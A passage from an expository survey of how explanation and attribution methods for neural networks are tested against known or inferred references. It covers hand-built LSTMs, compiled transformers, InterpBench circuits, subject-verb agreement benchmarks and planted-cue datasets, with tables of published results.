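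In the counting task, the network must decide whether a string has more a's than b's, which takes only one memory unit. Hao fixed the gates at almost exactly 1 and set the new value to v for an a and −v for a b, with v about 0.46. Reading "aaabb" takes the memory to v, 2v, 3v, 2v and v, and the network answers "true" if the memory ends at v or more. Every letter changes the memory by the same amount, so a faithful explanation should give all letters scores of about the same size, positive for a and negative for b.

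Gradient times input and integrated gradients produced such scores. Occlusion got the signs right but gave smaller scores to the rarer letter. In "aaabb", removing a b pushes the counter up to where tanh is flatter, so the output changes less.

Saliency gave every letter a score of zero. The network receives each letter as a row of slots, with a 1 in that letter's slot and 0 in the others, and Hao added up the scores of the slots. The slopes for the a slot and the b slot are exact opposites, so they cancel when added.

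Layer-wise relevance propagation failed on strings that begin with equal numbers of a's and b's. In "aabbb", it gave a nonzero score only to the last b. The counter is at zero after "aabb" and contributes nothing to the next step, so the method passes no relevance back to the first four letters.

### Two networks read "aacb"

In the subsequence task, the network must detect whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with any number of letters between the two. The string "aacb" contains ab twice, once with each a. The c doesn't form any of the four pairs in this string, so an explanation should highlight both a's and the b.

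Hao's counter network has four counters for the letters a to d and three for the bs, cs and ds that complete a pair. After "aacb" they stand at 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The as do not add to the pair counter themselves. They open the gate that lets the b add to it. The automaton network instead stores its current state and the latest letter, and overwrites both at every step. Both networks always answer correctly, but the attribution methods highlighted different letters:

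| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | second a, c, b |
| Saliency | second a, c, b | b |
| Gradient times input | b | b |
| Integrated gradients | both as, b | no clear pattern |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | b | b |

Occlusion replaces a letter with zeros, which reset the automaton network. A letter therefore gets a nonzero score whenever the letters after it would produce a different answer on their own. The first a is followed by "acb", which still contains ab, so its score is zero. The c is followed only by "b", so it gets a score it should not have.

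Saliency highlights the c in the counter network for another reason. It includes the slopes of the empty slots, and adding a little b at that position would raise the pair counter.

To compare the methods with numbers, Hao took 100 random strings that contained a listed pair, removed the highest-scored letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of each string removed, so lower is better:

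| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counter network but did little better than chance on the automaton network. Occlusion did better on the automaton network than on the counter network, even though it wrongly highlighted the c in "aacb" only on the automaton network. A method can therefore do well at removal without matching the reference.

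The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket. After "[([]" the answer is ")", and the unclosed "(" should get the largest score. All three gradient-based methods gave every bracket a score of zero, and occlusion only sometimes found the right bracket. Layer-wise relevance propagation found it, and gave smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets. These smaller scores reflect how the network works, because it stores unclosed brackets with weights that double towards the most recent one.

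### Bad methods or strange networks?

Some of these failures would also occur in trained networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation missed the a's in the counter network because the version Hao used passes no credit through gates, which every LSTM has. Occlusion gave both a's a score of zero, as it did with the two "greats". Whether that is a failure again depends on what the reference should record.

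Other failures come from the numbers Hao chose. An LSTM computes its gates with an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it, and Hao got extremely close by feeding it the value 50. The curve is so flat there that gradients nearly vanish, and the counter returns almost exactly to zero. Hao tested how this affects layer-wise relevance propagation on 1,000 strings that begin with equal numbers of as and bs. With a value of 12, the method left these beginnings blank in 99.8 per cent of strings. Lowering the value to 7 reduced this to 22.0 per cent, and the network's accuracy stayed at 100.0 per cent. At 4 the blanks almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 90.1 per cent.

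The weight that turns a letter into a counter step had a similar effect. At a weight of 8, gradient times input gave all zeros for "accb". Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at a weight of 64, but they were different from those at 8. The two networks treat whole letters almost identically, but integrated gradients also runs them on fractions of a letter, which they treat differently. A tenth of a letter counts almost in full at a weight of 64, but only about two-thirds at 8.

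Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs also use memory units as counters, so the design is plausible even if the extreme gate values are not. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared handwritten and trained networks directly. They wrote small networks that each isolate one behaviour, and trained ordinary networks on the same data. In a test where some features cancel the effect of others, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handwritten network and 0.060 on the trained one. The cancellation pushes the handwritten network's hidden units into a flat region, and Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units.

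On most of the other tests, methods did worse on trained networks. For interacting features, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0.000 to 0.084. This is weak evidence against the methods, because the reference describes the handwritten network, which the trained one only approximates. The cancellation result is more informative because the method did better despite that mismatch. It supports attributing some of the zeros from gradient-based methods to the handwritten network, but it does not explain every failure.

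A method can also fail because of its settings. Zhang and colleagues wrote a 17-layer image network that counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. They knew that every pixel in the coloured patches mattered. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed their test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the dark grey of the actual background. Nobody knows which baseline is right for ordinary photographs.

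Handwritten networks are also useful for finding bugs. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through a network, on a model with features that could not affect its prediction. The version in a popular software library gave these features large scores because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

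### Transformers compiled from programs

Current language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text together. Their attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform it at each position. In 2023, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLPs.

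One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its first line marks each x with a 1, and the compiler turns that line into an MLP. The other two lines average the marks over all positions up to the current one, and the compiler turns them into an attention head. For "xacx", the network outputs 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

The reference here is a circuit, meaning the components that compute the model's output and the connections between them. It can be used to test explanations of a model's internal mechanism. A correct circuit would distinguish Hao's counter network from the automaton network, but a list of important letters would not.

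Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place in the network's internal state. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced over 30 per cent of test programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. A tool that relies on sparse weights and separate variables could pass every test on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

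Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to fit their variables into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. It had begun to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of in a separate slot for each possible position. The program was therefore no longer an exact reference for the network, even though this training could change only how the network packed its variables.

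### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. They first assigned each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one. During training, they ran both networks on one input but replaced the activity of a matching component in each network with its activity on another input. The new network had to give the same output as the compiled one.

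This alone did not prevent unassigned components from affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced the activity of those components and penalised any resulting change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until they passed both checks on all validation data, and later expanded the collection to 86 models. These models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do.

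The reference is less certain than a compiled program because it depends on the values researchers substitute for components' activity to check it. When Gupta and colleagues set components to their average activity, only those in the circuit affected the output, but components outside the circuit also affected it when set to zero. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though researchers widely regard setting components to zero as unreliable.

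The InterpBench models also have a problem similar to Hao's saturated gates. Their gradients are very small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to keep. The two had done about equally well in earlier tests. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, also did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

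Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small models will not work on large language models. But the handwritten models have small gradients, so a method that depends on gradients might do better on an ordinary network.

### What researchers have done with known circuits since

Recent work uses known circuits to test methods other than circuit search as well. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" directly followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks each letter separately. Like Hao's pair of networks, they give the same answers by different mechanisms.

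In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the role of all 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, then asked AI agents to work out these roles by experiment. Agents are less likely to remember a published analysis of these circuits than of a famous one. The best agent chose the right category for 79 per cent of components, but the highest average score for describing what a component did was 0.59 out of 1. On an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. The answers for that circuit came from earlier human analysis, so they are not a known reference.

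Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used known circuits as training data for a network that predicts the circuits of other models. They tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their check. On a typical held-out case, the predictor ranked a connection from the circuit above one from outside it about 95 per cent of the time. The held-out cases were artificial, like the training data, so the predictor may have learned features that ordinary models lack.

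The most direct evidence on whether results carry over comes from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking how closely the output matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits from automatic search methods and counted how often this score preferred the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models:

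| Replacement for outside signals | InterpBench | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average signals | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The score has the same weakness in both settings, so InterpBench was useful for finding it. But the error rates on InterpBench greatly underestimated those on pretrained models. The tasks and models also differ, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from artificial training.

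Results for individual search methods carried over from InterpBench to pretrained models even less well. With signals from another prompt, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had the lowest error rate of four methods in InterpBench, at 2.5 per cent, but the highest in pretrained models, at 24.4 per cent. This is partly because InterpBench was too easy. On seven of its ten tasks, the method's circuits averaged 100 per cent agreement with the model, which left many ties, and Geng and colleagues do not count ties as errors.

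These networks have the architecture of modern models, and InterpBench has fairly realistic weights, but each model performs only one small task. On such tasks, they may closely resemble networks trained in the usual way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, extracting programs from small, ordinarily trained transformers. It often recovers simple programs when the transformers can handle inputs longer than those in training. A film-review classifier is much harder to imitate, because nobody has a short program for Tracr to compile that recognises sarcasm.

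## Inferred reference: grammatical agreement

Subject-verb agreement, as in the choice between "is" and "are", supplies an inferred reference for networks that nobody can read.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built a test on this idea. One of their sentences begins "the link provided by the editor above" and continues with "encourages". A network reads the words before the verb and predicts a singular verb. The argument that it relied on "link" goes like this:

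1. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, which here is "link".
2. The network chose the right number.
3. Nothing else in the sentence gives the number away.
4. Therefore the network relied on "link".

An explanation passes if its highest score falls on the subject. Researchers call this kind of test a pointing game.

This sentence is not a very good test, because "editor" is singular, like "link". A network that copied the number of the nearest noun would also choose "encourages", and an explanation that highlighted "editor" would then be faithful. "The link provided by the editors above" would be a better test, because "editors" is an attractor, a noun whose number matches the wrong verb form.

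### The Wikipedia sentences

The task and data come from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They were studying whether an LSTM could learn grammatical structure from plain text, not testing explanations. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The original text supplies the right answer, so nobody had to label the sentences by hand.

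The LSTM was wrong in only 0.83 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence that it could find the subject. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order. It had no verbs or prepositions to show which noun was the subject, yet it was wrong in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Most sentences are easy because the subject is close to the verb.

The two networks differed much more on sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM was wrong for 6.5 per cent of singular subjects and 5.4 per cent of plural ones, while the noun-only network was wrong in 46.4 per cent of cases. With four attractors, the full LSTM was wrong in 17.6 per cent of cases and the noun-only networks in up to 84 per cent. A right answer on a sentence with attractors is therefore much better evidence that a network found the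 subject than a right answer on a sentence without them.

The same results show that words other than the subject also matter. "The toys of the boy" needs a plural verb, but "the toys that the boy" needs a singular one, because "boy" is the subject of the next verb. A network that gets both right must use "of" and "that" as well as the nouns. The pointing game requires "toys" to have a higher score than "of", but the argument from grammar doesn't justify this.

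### Two experiments, two winners

Poerner and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the Wikipedia sentences. One was a copy of Linzen and colleagues' LSTM, and another was a GRU, a similar but simpler network. The other two were quasi-recurrent versions of these, which process several neighbouring words at once.

Each explanation method received two scores. The first is the share of sentences in which the highest-scored word is the subject, counting only sentences where the network chose the right number. The second is the share of all sentences, including those where the network chose wrongly, in which the highest-scored word is any noun with the number the network predicted. An explanation that scores "editor" highest in the example counts toward the second score but not the first.

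For comparison, a randomly chosen word is the subject 27 per cent of the time. The word just before the verb is the subject 66 to 67 per cent of the time, so a method could score quite well by always choosing that word.

One of the methods was LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. LIME deletes scattered words, which disrupts word order. LIMSSE instead samples 3,000 sequences of one to six consecutive words from the text, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the results.

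In the second experiment, Poerner and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the topic of newsgroup posts and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They then tested the classifiers on hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of the test documents and joining them ten at a time. If a classifier labels a hybrid as electronics, the word that the explanation scores highest should come from an electronics post. This reference is also inferred, but the inference is weaker because a positive review can contain negative sentences.

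The table gives the percentage of passes as a range over the four recurrent networks. LIMSSE's figures are for a version that uses the network's numerical output.

| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Hybrid reviews | Subject, right predictions | Noun with predicted number, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 83–87 | 93–94 | 62–67 | 52–55 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 79–85 | 84–92 | 86–91 | 52–63 |
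| DeepLIFT | 78–84 | 85–94 | 85–91 | 52–63 |
| Occlusion of one word | 60–78 | 71–84 | 85–91 | 44–50 |
| Integrated gradients | 60–81 | 84–90 | 78–90 | 46–54 |
| Gradient (length only) | 25–47 | 61–70 | 19–63 | 9–19 |
| Random word | 19–22 | 67–70 | 27 | 12–13 |
| Last word | – | – | 66–67 | 21–27 |

LIMSSE did best in eight of the ten combinations of classifier and collection, some of which use a convolutional network not shown in the table. On grammatical agreement, it found the subject about as often as a method that always picks the last word.

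LIMSSE's short samples explain the difference. A few words are often enough to recognise a topic or an opinion, but a verb can be far from its subject. One test sentence contains "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands", followed by a reference to the Norse era, so thirteen words separate the subject, "information", from the verb. Given only "of the christian religion to the", the network may well predict a singular verb, so "religion" gets credit. Poerner and colleagues found that LIMSSE highlighted any singular noun in this sentence, whatever its grammatical role.

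They recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only when short stretches of text are enough. Ranking the methods on hybrid documents alone would have put the wrong method first for agreement.

### Explaining one word rather than another

These networks only had to choose between singular and plural. A language model chooses the next word from tens of thousands, for several reasons at once. After "Can you stop the dog from", the word "barking" is likely partly because "from" takes a verb ending in "-ing" and partly because dogs bark. An ordinary explanation of why the model predicts "barking" mixes these reasons together.

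Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining why a model chose one word instead of another. If q(y) is the model's score for the next word y, ordinary gradient times input gives the word xᵢ the score

∇q(barking) · xᵢ,

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ. The contrastive version is

∇[q(barking) − q(crying)] · xᵢ.

Anything that raises the scores of both words equally cancels out in the contrast. For agreement, the two words are forms of the same verb, such as "encourages" and "encourage", so most of what remains should concern grammatical number.

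Yin and Neubig tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. They chose twelve sets of pairs and wrote rules to pick out the cue in each sentence, the word that determines the right choice. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank of the cue, which counts 1 if the cue has the highest score, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on. Averaged over all twelve sets, contrastive explanations matched the cues better than ordinary ones, but the results for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 were mixed:

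| Example | Random scores | Gradient × input, ordinary | Gradient × input, contrastive | Occlusion, ordinary | Occlusion, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't appear | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| This goose isn't bothering Edward | 0.760 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.673 |
| Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.718 | 0.836 |

Contrast made gradient times input worse on the two easier sets. Yin and Neubig had noticed that the ordinary version usually gives its highest score to the word just before the prediction. In the two easier sets, that word is nearly always the subject, so the ordinary version can pass without detecting number. The first set is the most informative of the three because another noun comes between the subject and the prediction. On that set, the ordinary version did worse than random scores, while the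 contrastive version did better.

Some of the rules that pick out the cue are doubtful. One set contains "Even these trucks have often slowed", where the model must prefer "often" to "ever". The rule marks "even" as the cue, but "even" is also in the ungrammatical version. "Ever" is wrong because the sentence lacks a word such as "not", and highlighting words in the sentence cannot show that one is missing.

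Agreement is easier because a parser can find the subject automatically, but the reference can still be wrong. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence as its reference, even when the verb belonged to another clause. Correcting the subjects raised the mean reciprocal rank of one method on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, without any change to the method or the model.

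### Newer models, different rankings

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 sentences from the same Wikipedia data and used contrastive explanations throughout. They tested two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The older version treats a transformer's attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes credit back through them. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which divides the output among the input words by following the attention heads but does not trace credit back through the MLPs.

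An explanation passed if the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. The percentages of passes for the larger model of each family were:

| Method | BERT large | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 88.5 | 61.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.0 | 82.3 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 64.1 | 77.9 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 55.5 | 57.9 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 21.2 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
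| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The three best methods on GPT-2 rank in the opposite order on Llama. The smaller models showed much the same pattern, and Arras and colleagues could not explain it, since the two families have similar components. They noticed that on Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the marker at the start of every text. The marker carries no information about grammatical number, and if it takes one of the top two places, it leaves only one for the subject.

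Anyone choosing a method for a new model can't rely on how that method ranked on an older one. Even the newest model here is far smaller than today's leading systems, and these methods need access to a model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models do not publish.

The argument from grammar establishes little about words other than the subject. One of Arras and colleagues' measures required a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other word. No method did much better than chance on it, and most did worse. Arras and colleagues concluded that the requirement was wrong. As the toy examples show, other words can be useful to a network.

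### When something else gives the number away

The verb after "few if any events in history" should be "are". The subject is "events", but "few" also shows that the verb must be plural. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that "few" is a reasonable clue, but an explanation that highlights it gets no points on either score.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, found other cases using an LSTM language model and sentences written from templates. For "The farmers smile and swim", the model must predict "swim" after reading the first four words. It was right in 99 per cent of such sentences, but layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the subject first in only 25 per cent. The first verb (here "smile") often scored higher, and it is already plural, so the model could get the number from it. This strategy is sound, but a faithful explanation of it would fail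 the pointing game.

The same method gave odd results even for the simplest sentences. For sentences like "The senators laugh", the model always chose the right verb form, but the method ranked the subject first in only 65 per cent of cases. The only other word before the verb is "The", which is the same in the singular and the plural.

Poerner and colleagues assume that the network relies on the subject and use this to judge the methods, whereas Hao trusts layer-wise relevance propagation and uses it to judge the network. Because of these assumptions, neither study can settle whether the method failed or the network did something unexpected when "The" has the highest score. Hao did find that the subject had the highest score more often on templates where the network was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. We would expect this if the method detected real reliance on the subject, but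 there were only ten templates.

A network can also choose the right form without any cue. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the same LSTM with a method that splits its output into contributions from chosen words and from the network's constants, the fixed numbers it adds whatever the input. They then checked how often each contribution alone would have favoured the right verb form:

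| Sentence type | Full network | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| Simple, plural subject | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural verb only when it has evidence for one. Verb frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural forms of the verbs in these tests occurred over five times as often as the singular forms in its training text. The table's figures themselves come from an attribution method. They changed considerably when Jumelet and colleagues changed how the method divides credit, but the conclusion stayed the same.

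If other networks have the same default, the argument from grammar is much weaker for singular subjects, which make up 68 per cent of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' data. A network with this default would choose "encourages" after "the link provided by the editor above" unless something pointed to a plural. As with linear models, the right score for "link" depends on what it is compared with. A faithful explanation might give it almost no credit compared with an absent word, but should say that it decided the answer compared with "links", because "links" would have changed the prediction.

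Newer models also use more than the subject. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested transformers on phrases like "the slogan on the posters were". A plural attractor, such as "posters" here, lowered the surprisal of the ungrammatical "were" by 2.4 bits, while a singular attractor had a much weaker effect after a plural subject. People make similar mistakes. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) argues that such errors may mean models use specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule of agreement. If so, some of their right answers probably come from the same heuristics.

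### Faithfulness or plausibility?

A parser could get a perfect score for finding the subject of every sentence without looking at the network. Its "explanations" would be the same for a network that had learned grammar and one that had learned to copy the last noun. The score measures faithfulness only to the extent that the network relied on the subject. Otherwise it measures how well the explanation matches a grammarian's analysis, which is a kind of plausibility. For this reason, Ding and Koehn (2021) use grammatical agreement tests to measure plausibility.

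Poerner and colleagues knew that a classifier may rely on words a human annotator would not mark. Their example is the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in the newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. The classifier had probably learned to associate the name with electronics. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked it as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Agreement tests don't use annotators, but an explanation still scores well by picking the word an annotator would choose.

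The exception is when the network predicts the wrong verb form. If it chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, an explanation can earn a point only by highlighting a different noun that is plural, so the parser would score zero. Poerner and colleagues had about 20,000 wrong predictions, and on these LIMSSE did almost as well as layer-wise relevance propagation. LIMSSE therefore does much worse only on correct predictions, where plausible and faithful explanations are hardest to tell apart. LIMSSE may still be unfaithful, because a method that highlights any noun with the predicted number will do well on wrong predictions even if it ignores grammar.

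Poerner and colleagues reply that an imperfect reference makes the absolute scores unreliable but not the comparisons between methods. Whether this is right depends on how far apart the methods' scores are. For the GRU, layer-wise relevance propagation found the subject in 90 per cent of sentences and LIMSSE in 62 per cent. LIMSSE could be equally faithful only if, in at least 14 per cent of sentences, the subject was the wrong reference, LIMSSE was right and layer-wise relevance propagation was wrong. That is unlikely, especially as LIMSSE's short samples already explain its failure.

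The reply does not hold for small differences between methods. DeepLIFT scored 91 per cent on the GRU, one point more than layer-wise relevance propagation. A handful of sentences like "few if any events" in every thousand could reverse that order. The reply also fails if the errors in the reference favour one kind of method. In short sentences, a method that tends to highlight the last word scores higher than it should, as ordinary gradient times input probably did in Yin and Neubig's test.

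### Changing the subject's number

Researchers can check the inference directly by replacing "link" with "links" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the network switches from "encourages" to "encourage", its output depended on the subject's number, even if it defaults to singular verbs. They then restore "link" and change "editor" to "editors". If the network still produces "encourages", it was not matching the verb to the nearest noun.

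This check does not require assuming that nothing else indicates the grammatical number. If we change "events" to "event" in "few if any events in history" and the network still chooses "are", then "few" was enough for a plural verb. "Events" may still have influenced the original choice, because either word might be enough without the other, like the two "greats" in the film review.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used such pairs to follow Pythia language models through training. A model got credit only if it chose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 training steps, the models always preferred the singular. They would have been right on half of the individual sentences, but none got even 2 per cent of the pairs right, because always choosing the singular earns no credit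 when sentences are scored in pairs. After 2,000 steps, the median for ten models with 410 million parameters was 96.9 per cent.

The altered text is still ordinary English, which is an advantage over deleting words. But the check works only for words that have both a singular and a plural form. It also shows only whether a word can change the answer, and doesn't measure the word's share of the credit. Poerner and colleagues and Arras and colleagues required only that the model get the original sentence right. Keeping only sentences that also pass both swaps would make the subject a much safer reference.

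### What happens inside the models

Pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number can also show how a model carries that number to the verb. Researchers run the model on "The key to the cabinet", but replace the activity of some components with their activity on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", those components carry the subject's number.

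Yao and colleagues measure this with the agreement gap G, the logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are". Let G₁ be the gap for the singular sentence, G₂ the gap for the plural one, and G′ the gap for the singular sentence after the replacement. The sufficiency of the components is

(G₁ − G′) / (G₁ − G₂).

If G₁ is 3, G₂ is −3 and the replacement brings the gap to 0, the components have a sufficiency of 50 per cent. Yao and colleagues also measure necessity, the proportion of the gap that disappears when the components are set to their average activity.

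In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, 18 neurons and a single attention head captured the main route from subject to verb. The same components also worked for other kinds of agreement and for natural sentences from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues found candidate neurons with relevance patching, an attribution method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, then confirmed them by intervening on them. Attribution scores are safer for suggesting what to test than for giving final answers. *RelP* (2025), which introduced relevance patching, reports that the method found more faithful neuron circuits for agreement than integrated gradients did.

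Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced agreement in a smaller Pythia model through phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". They broke the model's activity down into features, which are easier for people to interpret than neurons. Some features detect the number of the main subject. Others detect the start of the phrase or clause after the subject and help carry the subject's number past it, and a third group promotes singular or plural verbs. This supports crediting words like "that" and "of" as well as the subject. The small circuit they analysed in detail accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's performance, so other routes may also contribute.

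The limited results from larger models are similar. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 1,200 prompts with attractors. Intervening on the internal signal for number could make the models choose the wrong verb form.

Researchers have not found such a compact circuit for every kind of agreement. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) compared sentences about "Alice" with sentences about "Alice and Bob", where "and" makes the subject plural although each name is singular. On the singular sentences, a circuit of 12 attention heads reached 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-2. On the plural ones, a circuit of 23 heads reached only 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-2. Africa suspects that the search missed components,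 so this result is weak evidence about how GPT-2 handles subjects joined by "and".

These studies are good evidence that the subject's number affects which verb form the model produces, but they don't rule out other influences. If both sentences in a pair contain "few", or if the model favors singular verbs by default, swapping activity between the sentences leaves that influence unchanged. The method can detect only the effects of what differs between the two sentences, and the researchers chose to vary the subject.

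A model's circuit can also change while its answers stay the same. In Yao and colleagues' larger model, two attention heads carried the grammatical number early in training, but a different head carried it by the end, with hardly any change in accuracy. Agreement is therefore a suitable reference for methods that score words, but not for methods meant to describe the mechanism.

The inference is most secure when researchers remove the other cues. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on template sentences in which only the subject indicated the verb's number. The models were over 99 per cent accurate with zero to three nouns between subject and verb. Blocking the connection from subject to verb in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the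 information travelled through another layer. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) calls a model a "grey box" when researchers can't read its weights but know its cues because they adapted its training data, for example by planting a cue.

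## Inferred reference: planted cues and artificial grammars

A natural sentence may contain a clue that nobody thought of, such as the word "few", which shows that "events" is plural. Researchers can rule out most such clues by making the data themselves. Suppose they randomly relabel each film review in a collection as positive or negative. They add the made-up word "zib" to every review labelled positive and "zab" to every review labelled negative. The original text no longer predicts the label, so a classifier that gets the labels right must be using the planted words, and a faithful explanation should highlight them.

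### What accuracy proves

Let us say that the classifier uses the cue in a review if swapping "zib" for "zab", or the reverse, would change its answer. Let u be the share of reviews for which this is true. On these reviews the classifier can be right every time. On the others it gives the same answer with either word, and because a coin decided the label, that answer is right half the time. The accuracy a can therefore be no higher than

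a ≤ u + ½(1 − u), which rearranges to u ≥ 2a − 1.

A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy must use the cue in at least 90 per cent of reviews, but one with 75 per cent accuracy may use it in as few as half.

The bound does not identify the reviews in which the classifier ignores the cue. If it ignores the cue in 10 per cent of reviews, it still gets half of those right by chance, so discarding its wrong answers removes only half of these reviews. For those that remain, an explanation that leaves out "zib" may be faithful, but the test will count it as a failure. Researchers can find such reviews by swapping the planted word in each review, as they can swap "link" for "links" in an agreement test.

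The bound also applies only to the label, while most attribution methods explain a number, such as the probability of the positive label. A classifier that always follows the planted word might still give a probability of 0.99 for an enthusiastic review and 0.90 for a bored one. Small scores for the natural words would be faithful to that difference, even at 100 per cent accuracy.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) cover the case where the original input still helps predict the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so without the cue no model's expected accuracy can exceed p, the larger of r and 1 − r. By the same reasoning as before, u is at least (a − p)/(1 − p). If 80 per cent of the labels are kept, an accuracy of 95 per cent guarantees only that the model uses the cue on at least 75 per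 cent of inputs.

### Changing labels without changing the text

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, planted a rule by changing labels, without adding any words. They picked two words at random and gave the same label to every review containing both, choosing whichever label was rarer among those reviews. In their illustration, all reviews about cotton candy become positive, including one complaining that the candy ruined the writer's day.

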